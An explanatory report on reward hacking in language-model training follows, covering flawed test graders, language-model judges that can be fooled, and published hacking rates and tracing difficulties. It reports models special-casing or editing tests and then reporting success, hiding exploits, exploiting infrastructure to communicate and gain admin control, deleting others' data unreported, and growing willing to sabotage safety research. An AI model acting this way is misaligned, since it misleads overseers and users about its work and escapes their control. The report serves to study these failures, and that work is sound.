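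The last three kinds mainly cause a grader to reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from an older benchmark. In one, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described problem and still fail. In the other, the tests load a function called `get_annotation` and crash if the model has chosen a different name.

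A task whose test requires a name the instruction doesn't state can end up rewarding only hacks, like the impossible integral task. A model can't work out the name from the instruction, but it can get it from a leaked test or the stored history, or remember it from earlier training. An overly strict test therefore makes any leak more harmful, because honest attempts that would otherwise earn some of the reward fail.

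Instructions written by language models add another source of disagreement. Rajan found 15 passing solutions in SWE-smith's training data that followed the model-written bug report more closely than the reference solution did. In these cases the reference solution is doubtful, and checking patches against it would penalize the model for following its instructions.

Faults in the software around a task can also produce wrong scores. *Avalon-M1* distinguishes a session that crashes, which the developer can discard, from a fault that returns a score of zero, which goes into training as a real result. General Reasoning warns that these false zeros correlate with the model's behavior. For instance, if a time limit cuts off slow submissions, the model may learn to avoid whatever makes them slow, including thorough work.

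Graders can also give an attempt credit it didn't earn. Auriel W lists environments that fail to reset fully, so that one attempt gets credit for something a previous attempt did. Others return a default value when a request times out, which teaches the model that the action always succeeds. Wang, Li and colleagues found that in MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the harness records no score when a malformed submission crashes the scoring code, but doesn't treat the run as a failure.

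### Language-model graders that reward presentation

No set of tests can score a medical explanation or a short story. For such work, developers often give a language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have it decide which ones the response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers assume the grader will check whether the response actually meets each criterion.

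A model used as a grader sometimes barely examines the response. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested graders on responses with no content, such as a single colon. GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted punctuation alone as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a model that discovered this kind of response during training and ended up producing little more than the opening words of a solution. The survey attributes the problem to graders solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, and finds that larger models do this more.

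Most failures are subtler. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score on a criterion when the response lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this kind of error grows during training. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the grader's decisions. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and counted how many all three checkers rejected.

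| Training grader | Subject | New credit that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model appeared to be learning mostly how to satisfy that grader. The weak grader's errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, giving credit for claims that the response only implied, and accepting text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

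A better grader helped a lot here, even though the survey found that larger models are easier to fool. The two results come from different tests, and a grader that checks a detailed rubric well could still accept a colon as the answer to a math problem.

Graders may also give higher scores to certain kinds of writing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such preferences by training a small model with an ordinary grader plus a bonus for a single feature, such as particular words, a set format, or praise for its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell.

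Self-praise did the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it to 36.1. The model found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training on the real task also reinforced that feature.

The bonus in these experiments was large and consistent, and a real grader's preferences are probably weaker and less consistent. But Wang, Hao and colleagues cite reports of self-praise, flattery and excessive length from ordinary training runs, so the basic problem also occurs outside this setup.

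In some harnesses, a response can influence the grader more directly. WebArena inserts the model's answer into the grader's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends, so an answer written as an instruction to the grader can change the verdict.

Like a test that checks too little, an incomplete rubric can lead even a careful grader to reward worse responses. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

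*Avalon-M1* lists language-model grader failures in 11 environments, but most were mundane faults, such as graders timing out, receiving too much text or replying without a verdict. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often a model's presentation sways the grader. A swayed grader is also harder to spot in a log, because it returns a normal verdict.

### One task or every task

Some of these flaws affect a single task, and others affect every task that uses the same software. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks, and most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The shared flaws caused nearly all the score inflation. They allowed Wang, Li and colleagues to score nearly perfectly on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks, while many of the task-specific flaws barely changed the score.

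Thin tests and broken tasks are usually confined to individual tasks, because each task has its own tests and instruction. Misplaced trust usually comes from the harness. Most leaks do too, because one script builds the containers for a whole collection and one piece of code writes the feedback. Constant-answer scores fall in between, since they typically come from one environment's scoring rule or mix of cases. With language-model graders, a gap in a rubric affects one task, but the grader's tendencies and prompt layout affect every task it scores.

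Whether tasks share a flaw matters more in training than in a benchmark. A patch that returns "memoryview" earns reward only when the Django task comes up. Searching the git history can earn reward on hundreds of tasks, so the model has many more chances to discover it, and each success reinforces the same behavior. But a developer can fix a shared flaw with one change, while thin tests have to be fixed task by task.

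That one change doesn't automatically reach every copy. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the future history from their containers, but Jain notes that Cursor was still using containers from before the fix. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-PolyBench's published containers were free of the leak, but its build code reintroduced it for anyone who built their own.

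## What developers have reported about test special-casing

A flawed grader affects a model only if the model exploits the flaw. Since early 2025, developers have published a fair amount of evidence that models do, and special-casing tests is one of the best-documented exploits. Some of the figures come from training, where a successful hack changes the model. Others come from dedicated tests, which evaluators often design to elicit hacking, and a few come from real use. The figures can differ greatly between settings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 1% of the time on a subset of its training tasks and 55% of the time on a test made up of impossible tasks.

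### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that in evaluations the model occasionally special-cased tests when used in coding tools such as Claude Code. The model usually returned the values the tests expected, but sometimes it edited the tests to match its own output. It tended to special-case tests after several attempts at a general solution had failed, for instance because the tests contradicted each other. It often added a code comment disclosing the special case. Anthropic later said that it detected the tendency only late in training.

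Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported hacking rates. According to an automated classifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 54% of the time in one training environment and 4% in another. The two newer models hacked 15% and 13% of the time in the first environment and 2% in the second. The card identifies the environments only by number, so it's hard to know whether the first had a weaker grader, harder tasks or both. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than 13 times as often in one as in the other, so an average over a whole suite could easily hide the environments where models learn to hack.

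The Claude 4 models still produced the same kinds of hack. In one transcript, Opus 4 had to track the size of expressions in a query parser. One test expected a size of 10, and the model couldn't work out why, so it wrote a branch that returns 10 for that test's input. It called this "clearly a hack", tried a few alternatives and submitted the hack anyway. In another transcript, a test contradicted the written requirements, and Opus 4 built a wrapper object that returned ready-made text to the test. In its closing message, it reported that all tests passed and described the workaround as "compatibility logic", so a user who read only that message could easily miss what had happened.

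Developers other than Anthropic have had this problem too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code. When asked, the models showed they knew users wouldn't want this. Instructions didn't help much. In METR results reproduced in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

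### The impossible-task test

Anthropic's most direct measure of how a model behaves when stuck is a set of coding tasks with no honest solution. Each task resembles an ordinary user request but contains an obstacle that Anthropic planted without telling the model, such as a bug in a test or a missing dependency. The integral task with the wrong expected value is one example. The model works in a sandbox that accepts all its actions, and in the later version of the test it can keep trying until it gives up or hacks the task. A classifier labels the result.

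Each model takes the test with minimal instructions and again with instructions to write a general solution, not to hard-code test cases, and to report any faulty test or unreasonable task. The first three rows below come from the Claude 4 card, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Hacking rate, minimal instructions | Hacking rate when told not to hack |
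|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |

The instruction made essentially no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the integral task with minimal instructions, it special-cased all four tests, even though only one was faulty. With the longer instructions, it special-cased only the faulty test, which the user had told it not to do, and then reported that every test had passed.

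The Claude 4 figures in the table are corrections. Anthropic originally reported that the instruction cut hacking to 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. It published the correct figures, 19% and 7%, in August 2025 alongside Opus 4.1, and updated the original card in September. The correction reverses the card's conclusion that Opus 4 responded better to the instruction than Sonnet 4 did. The original figures showed a more than ninefold reduction for Opus 4, but the corrected reductions are about 2.7-fold for Opus 4 and about sevenfold for Sonnet 4. The caption under the card's table still gives the old comparison, so the table is the part to quote.

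Anthropic's models did not improve steadily on this test. Opus 4.5 hacked about as often as Sonnet 4.5 with minimal instructions but considerably more often when told not to, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.5 was less responsive to the instruction. Comparing models across the two cards is risky. Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4, yet its rate with minimal instructions is 80%, compared with 51% for Opus 4, and some of that difference may come from changes in the test.

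These rates are also a poor guide to how often users will encounter a hack, since most real requests have an honest solution. They are more informative about training on accidentally impossible tasks, because a model that hacks in half of its attempts will almost certainly produce at least one hack in a group of 16.

### Rates on tasks with honest solutions

The same cards report much lower rates on difficult coding problems that models can solve honestly. Anthropic picked these problems from its training tasks because earlier models tended to hack them. On the set used for the Claude 4 models, the hacking rate measured by the classifier was 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9% for Opus 4 and 4% for Sonnet 4. On the set in the later card, it was 14% for Opus 4.1 and 0% for Opus 4.5.

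This is real progress, but it is probably exaggerated because Anthropic chose problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hacked. A newer model that hacked just as often, but on different problems, would look much better on this set. The problems also come from the training distribution, so a newer model may have trained on them after Anthropic fixed their graders.

Anthropic also runs each solution on hidden tests that vary the visible cases, to catch code that works only on the examples the model could see. Sonnet 4's solutions failed these 12% of the time, three times the classifier's figure. Solutions can also fail hidden tests through ordinary error, which probably explains some of the gap, and some may be special-casing that the classifier missed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked both methods against human review on programming problems and found that a language-model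 judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous hacks and that hidden tests added very little.

The figures closest to the training process come from monitors that Anthropic runs on reinforcement learning episodes. On the subset it reports, the hacking rate was 10% for Opus 4.1, 2% for Sonnet 4.5, and 1% for both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Even a 1% rate can produce many hacks in a large training run. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run, for example, made about 25,000 attempts in each training step. A 1% rate at that scale would mean about 250 hacks per step, and training would reinforce most of the ones that passed.

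For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also looked for problems that its monitors weren't designed to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from much of the training run, then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Anthropic found cases where Opus 4.5 declared a programming task complete because some of the tests had passed, and others where it tried to submit several answers to one question. Anthropic saw no sign of goals unrelated to completing the task.

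One finding resembles special-casing but involves no code. On roughly 1% of science and math questions in training, the model's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive. Typically, it reasoned confidently to one answer and then submitted a different one. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognized the question and returned an answer it already knew to be correct. In an extreme case, a partly trained version of the model kept stating that the answer to an ambiguous visual question was F but kept writing E, and finally submitted E, the expected answer.

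A review this broad is good at finding strange behavior but worse at finding a tidy special case. If a transcript contains hundreds of lines of ordinary debugging and one branch that returns a test's expected value, the summary may well omit that branch.

It's also unclear what caused the improvement after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic expanded its monitoring and trained human reviewers to recognize hacks in its coding environments. It also made the environments harder to exploit, matched their instructions to what the grader rewarded, and made the reward signal more robust. The published rates don't separate the effects of these changes, so they don't help developers decide whether to spend money on better graders or better monitors.

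### How much other developers disclose

NIST notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they started using reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development, and that they have described efforts to detect it. Their accounts vary a lot in the amount and kind of detail they give.

OpenAI has published excerpts from the written reasoning of models that decided to hack during training. In the ones Rogero reprints, one model plans to make a verification function always return true, and another notices that the tests only call the main program and check what it returns, so it can skip the work. These excerpts are unusually clear evidence that models sometimes special-case tests on purpose, but they don't show how often. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model to believe that the grader rewarded one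 thing and people wanted another. The model strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and this preference grew as training progressed.

OpenAI has also disclosed that it failed to notice hacking during training, though the models exploited its own infrastructure rather than a task's tests. For more than two months in 2026, its models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to act with administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

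METR, an evaluator outside OpenAI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. On one task, the model concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR concluded that the results weren't a robust measure of what the model could do.

Google has published shortcut rates from a Gemini 4 training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that its agents turned to other commands after it blocked certain GitHub actions. It also published benchmark curves from training with and without a hack blocker, which Rogero reads as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. Cursor reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro when Jain cut off access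 to the stored git history and most of the internet. This was the largest drop of any model in the comparison.

*Avalon-M1* describes graders in much more detail than either Anthropic card but doesn't give a hacking rate for each flaw. Anthropic reports hacking rates without identifying the graders involved. A developer would have to publish both grader details and hacking rates for the same training run, ideally from before and after a repair, for readers to work out how much hacking a particular flaw causes.

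### Where released models stand

The most recent comparison of released models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

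Gray Swan lists results for 20 models. The table combines figures from its tracker with others from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
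| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places. The result for Fable 5.2 is probably informative about Claude Mythos 5.2 as well, since thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer isn't a reliable guide to its behavior.

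An outside company runs the benchmark and keeps the scenarios private, so developers can't easily train on them. But it covers much more than special-casing, and each score is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model could score 4%, almost exactly Fable 5.2's result, by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The score doesn't distinguish these patterns, which matters to someone looking for a bad training environment because the first would point to a specific learned hack. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%, since agents have opportunities to cheat like these many times a day.

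Other dedicated tests give different results, partly because they give models different opportunities to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text by an intended route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%. These models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, and the tasks are different, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure progress.

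*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function that affects the evaluation. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yet Sonnet 4.5 hacked 53% of Anthropic's impossible tasks. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference between its two results, because a model has less reason to take a shortcut if it can finish the task properly. Rogero notes that Thaman found some models that behaved well on the standard tasks but hacked on harder versions.

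Cursor's June 2026 audit, which caught Claude Opus 4.8 retrieving known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, also shows how much hacking can change between versions of a model. Jain compared scores before and after restricting access to the answers:

| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
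| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |

These drops indirectly measure answer retrieval, which differs from special-casing. However, one agent in the audit did obtain hidden tests and hardcode the expected error message. The size of the drop also depends on the setup. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings and more than 8 points at the two highest. Models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

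Jain concludes that newer models hack much more, but that OpenAI's GPT models don't show the same escalation. Other evidence on this is mixed. Rogero cites one benchmark on which more capable models hack more, except for Claude models, and another on which more capable models hack less. Despite the reassuring result for Opus 4.6, METR found that the model tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of its MirrorCode benchmark.

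There is less evidence from real use. Transluce, a research organization, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. According to Rogero, it found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions had no incident, so the collection can't show how often such incidents happen. It does suggest that users encounter test tampering outside evaluations.

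### Why a low rate doesn't clear the training environments

OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 Astra on sound environments, but the 0.8% rate is weak evidence of that. The rate measures what the model does on Gray Swan's tasks, not which wrong solutions OpenAI's graders would accept.

A model may have trained on a hackable task without ever finding the hack. In Cursor's comparison, closing off the leaked answers lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points. Anyone who tested the benchmark only with Opus 4.6 would have thought it was fine. The answers were available to both models, but Opus 4.8 looked for them more readily. Since developers reuse environments, a later model may well learn to hack from a flaw that an earlier one ignored.

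Developers can also suppress a habit after the model has learned it. Rogero describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that learning to hack made a model more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. The model would have done well on a test of short, chat-like questions, even though its training environments had taught it to cheat.

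The measurements can also miss hacks. A classifier counts only those it detects, and a patch that handles only the tested cases may look like normal code. If a developer improves its classifier and its environments at the same time, the reported hacking rate could rise despite the better environments.

The Opus 4.5 card is the clearest example of a low hacking rate alongside environments that a model could still exploit. The model's hacking rate was 0% on the problems that earlier models had tended to hack, yet Anthropic explains in the same card that it is hard to prevent every hack in training. Since the Claude 4 models, it has therefore used prompts that present reward hacking as acceptable in many of its coding environments, including those most susceptible to hacking. The aim is to stop a hack learned in one environment from leading to worse behavior elsewhere. This may be a sensible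 precaution, but it leaves the grader unchanged.

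## Why a learned hack is hard to trace to its environment

A developer who finds that a new model special-cases tests will want to fix the grader that rewarded this behavior in training. The fix may take an afternoon, but finding the right grader among thousands can be much harder, because a trained model contains no record of where it learned a behavior. A model can also learn a hack in one environment and use it in many others, so although the environments where it now hacks are the obvious ones to check first, some of them may not have contributed to the problem.

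### One set of weights

In ordinary training, every environment changes the same weights, and training software generally combines the gradients from many attempts into one update. After many updates, nobody can separate one environment's contribution to a weight from the others'. If the Django task rewards the patch that returns "memoryview", the update changes the weights that the model also uses to fix bugs in every other repository.

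Sharing weights across tasks is useful because practice on some tasks improves a model at others, but it can also make the model worse at tasks it isn't practicing. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents trained in a single environment and tested in others. Most of their scores went up. But after training on BabyAI, where an agent follows simple instructions in a grid world, one model's score on the simulated online store WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. The agent had trouble using valid actions in the unfamiliar setting. A developer who saw only the WebShop score would probably look for a fault in WebShop.

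*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental method that confines the updates from suspicious attempts to separate parameters, which the developer can delete after training.

### How far a hack spreads

How far a hack spreads seems to depend heavily on the model and the tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in hackable coding environments. They then gave it new coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these problems. The rate rose only slightly on a second set, built from SWE-bench tasks, even though the training tasks were also agentic coding. It also rose only slightly on short text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note for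 a grader that counts words like "grateful".

Hacks can also spread between different kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code graders raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer who investigated that code gaming by checking only the coding graders would never find the cause. But the model was an attacker trained to exploit rewards, so the spread may well be weaker in ordinary training.

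Rajan cites a November 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalizes to broader misalignment. In that work, a model that had learned to hack became more willing to sabotage safety research. None of the coding graders rewarded sabotage, so searching for environments that did would not have revealed the source.

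In August 2026 Anthropic described a larger experiment of this kind, in which it trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments with known flaws. Models had hacked some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task, including in simulated situations unlike the training tasks. The same model before this training didn't go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

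This is probably the most realistic evidence of spread, because the environments and their flaws are real. In a production suite, however, these 80 environments would be mixed with many sound ones, and the effect could be much weaker.

Other researchers have had trouble producing any general habit of hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, built to study how hacking emerges. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on the Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the recorded "hacks" were genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

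EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, a Qwen 3 model and a GPT-OSS model both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, the GPT-OSS model still hacked in about 25% of cases, while the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to hack, but only the GPT-OSS model had picked up a general tendency to do it. The same flawed environment could therefore teach one model a lasting habit of hacking and do almost no harm to another.

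Rajan's audit measured graders and made no claim about their effect on models, but it cites a preregistered, direct test of whether weak graders hurt training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on the same 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One version earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise.

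After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new exercises, averaged over five pairs of runs. Zhang's upper bound on the gap is 0.75 points. Of the 2,821 solutions that the weak tests rewarded but that failed the stronger tests, about 48% contained real bugs. But the share of such solutions didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training was probably selecting among existing errors, not teaching the model to exploit the tests.

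These results are fairly good evidence that training with a hackable grader doesn't always teach a model to hack. But they come from short training runs on short exercises, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model working in a large repository. The kind of flaw probably matters too, because each weak MBPP test rewards its own unrelated bug, while a shared flaw such as a leaked git history rewards the same behavior across many tasks.

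Zhang's most useful result for tracing may be a check made before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and noted which exercises accepted wrong ones. This predicted quite well where wrong code would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). But rewarding wrong code did not measurably harm the model's performance on new exercises. A developer can therefore accurately identify the tasks that rewarded wrong answers and still not know whether any of them changed the model's general behavior.

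### When several environments teach the same hack

Suppose a suite has 3,000 environments, and three of them reward the same hack, such as reading the hidden tests. Any one of the three is enough to teach it. To find the source, the developer removes one environment at a time, retrains the model from the same starting point and checks whether it still hacks. The model hacks every time, because at least two of the three environments are always still in the suite. After 3,000 retraining runs, the developer has not identified any of the three as a source.

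Xiaomi reported a cost of $2.6 million for one model's reinforcement learning, and at that price those runs would cost $7.8 billion. A cheaper search would train on half of the suite at a time and check whether the model hacks, which shows whether to look in that half or the other for an environment that teaches the hack. Twelve halvings reduce 3,000 environments to one, so finding all three such environments would take about 36 runs, or roughly $94 million, plus a few more to confirm that the hack is gone.

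Even this search works only if one environment is enough to teach the model the hack. The model might need at least two of the three, perhaps because one alone doesn't offer enough successes.

| Experiment | If any one of the three is enough | If it takes two of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the three and retrain | Model still hacks | Model still hacks |
| Train on one of the three alone | Model hacks | Model doesn't hack |
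| Remove all three and retrain | Model doesn't hack | Model doesn't hack |

If a model must train on two flawed environments to learn the hack, each environment passes both of the single-environment tests. The halving search also fails once the last two flawed environments are in different halves, because training on either half alone doesn't produce the hack.

The numbers above are invented, but such overlap is probably common. For example, leaked reference answers turned up in 60 of the 147 *Avalon-M1* environments. A model can also learn the same habit from different flaws. A test that checks too little, an impossible task and a wrong answer key can all reward a model for returning whatever value the test expects.

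The published experiments avoid this problem by comparing whole sets of environments. Anthropic trained a model on all 80 flawed environments together. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by hardcoding the expected answers or by quitting before the tests run. Its control is the same environment with the vulnerabilities patched, which isolates the effect of the flaws. It repeats each condition four or five times because training runs vary.

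A comparison like this can show that the flaws as a group changed the model, but not which ones did. The result could look the same whether all 103 problems contributed equally or ten of them caused nearly all of the change. To find out, researchers would have to train on many subsets of the problems, with several runs for each.

Random variation makes small effects even harder to find. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times, changing only the random seed. A habit that Nautiyal had planted appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts across the three runs. If removing one environment lowered a hack's frequency by five percentage points, a developer would need very many runs to notice.

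### Why the records can mislead

Real suites, unlike the one assumed so far, rarely stay the same from run to run. General Reasoning, for instance, merged fixes into most of the *Avalon-M1* environments. An environment where the model learned a hack early in training may have a sound grader by the time anyone investigates, so the developer needs the version the model trained on. Changes in the mix of training data also make it difficult to compare one model directly with the next, as Anthropic notes about its own models.

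In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training data. A model might discover the git history trick in one environment during the first week, then try it elsewhere, succeed in 200 other environments, and get reinforced each time. By the end of training, the logs would contain thousands of hacks in those 200 environments and only a handful in the first. Any of the 200 could have sustained the habit, but perhaps only the first made the trick easy enough to discover. Ranking environments by how often the model hacks them would put the original source near the bottom.

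A learned hack may come from outside the suite. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on example solutions written by another model. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that if as little as 1% of these examples contain hacks, the model can pick up the habit. The habit then resurfaces during reinforcement learning, which amplifies it and carries it into other kinds of task. In that case, the environments where hacking increases are only reinforcing a habit the model already had.

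That route also lets a hack pass from one model to another. If an older model learned to special-case in an environment that the developer has since deleted, its solutions may still be in the fine-tuning data for the next model, and a search of the current suite would not find that environment. Rajan found wrong but passing patches in this kind of fine-tuning data.

### Habits with a distinctive marker

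A habit is much easier to trace when it leaves an unusual mark. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. Prompts in some other environments did mention one, so Anthropic had an obvious place to look. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

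Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again. The rollback didn't require identifying the source, because it undid whatever the model had learned in those three days, including anything nobody had noticed. Anthropic needed to know where the habits came from only to change the environments, and even then it could change every suspicious one without working out how much each had contributed.

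This works only if somebody notices the habit quickly. Anthropic didn't discover Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing until late in training, when a rollback would probably have discarded far more training.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes OpenAI's clearest success in tracing a learned habit to its source. OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. This didn't seem very alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

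OpenAI then found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI next compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

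This explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses, but they had also become more common in other responses. OpenAI tracked the mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though only the Nerdy condition had rewarded them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes how reusing a model's outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit.

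OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit too. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

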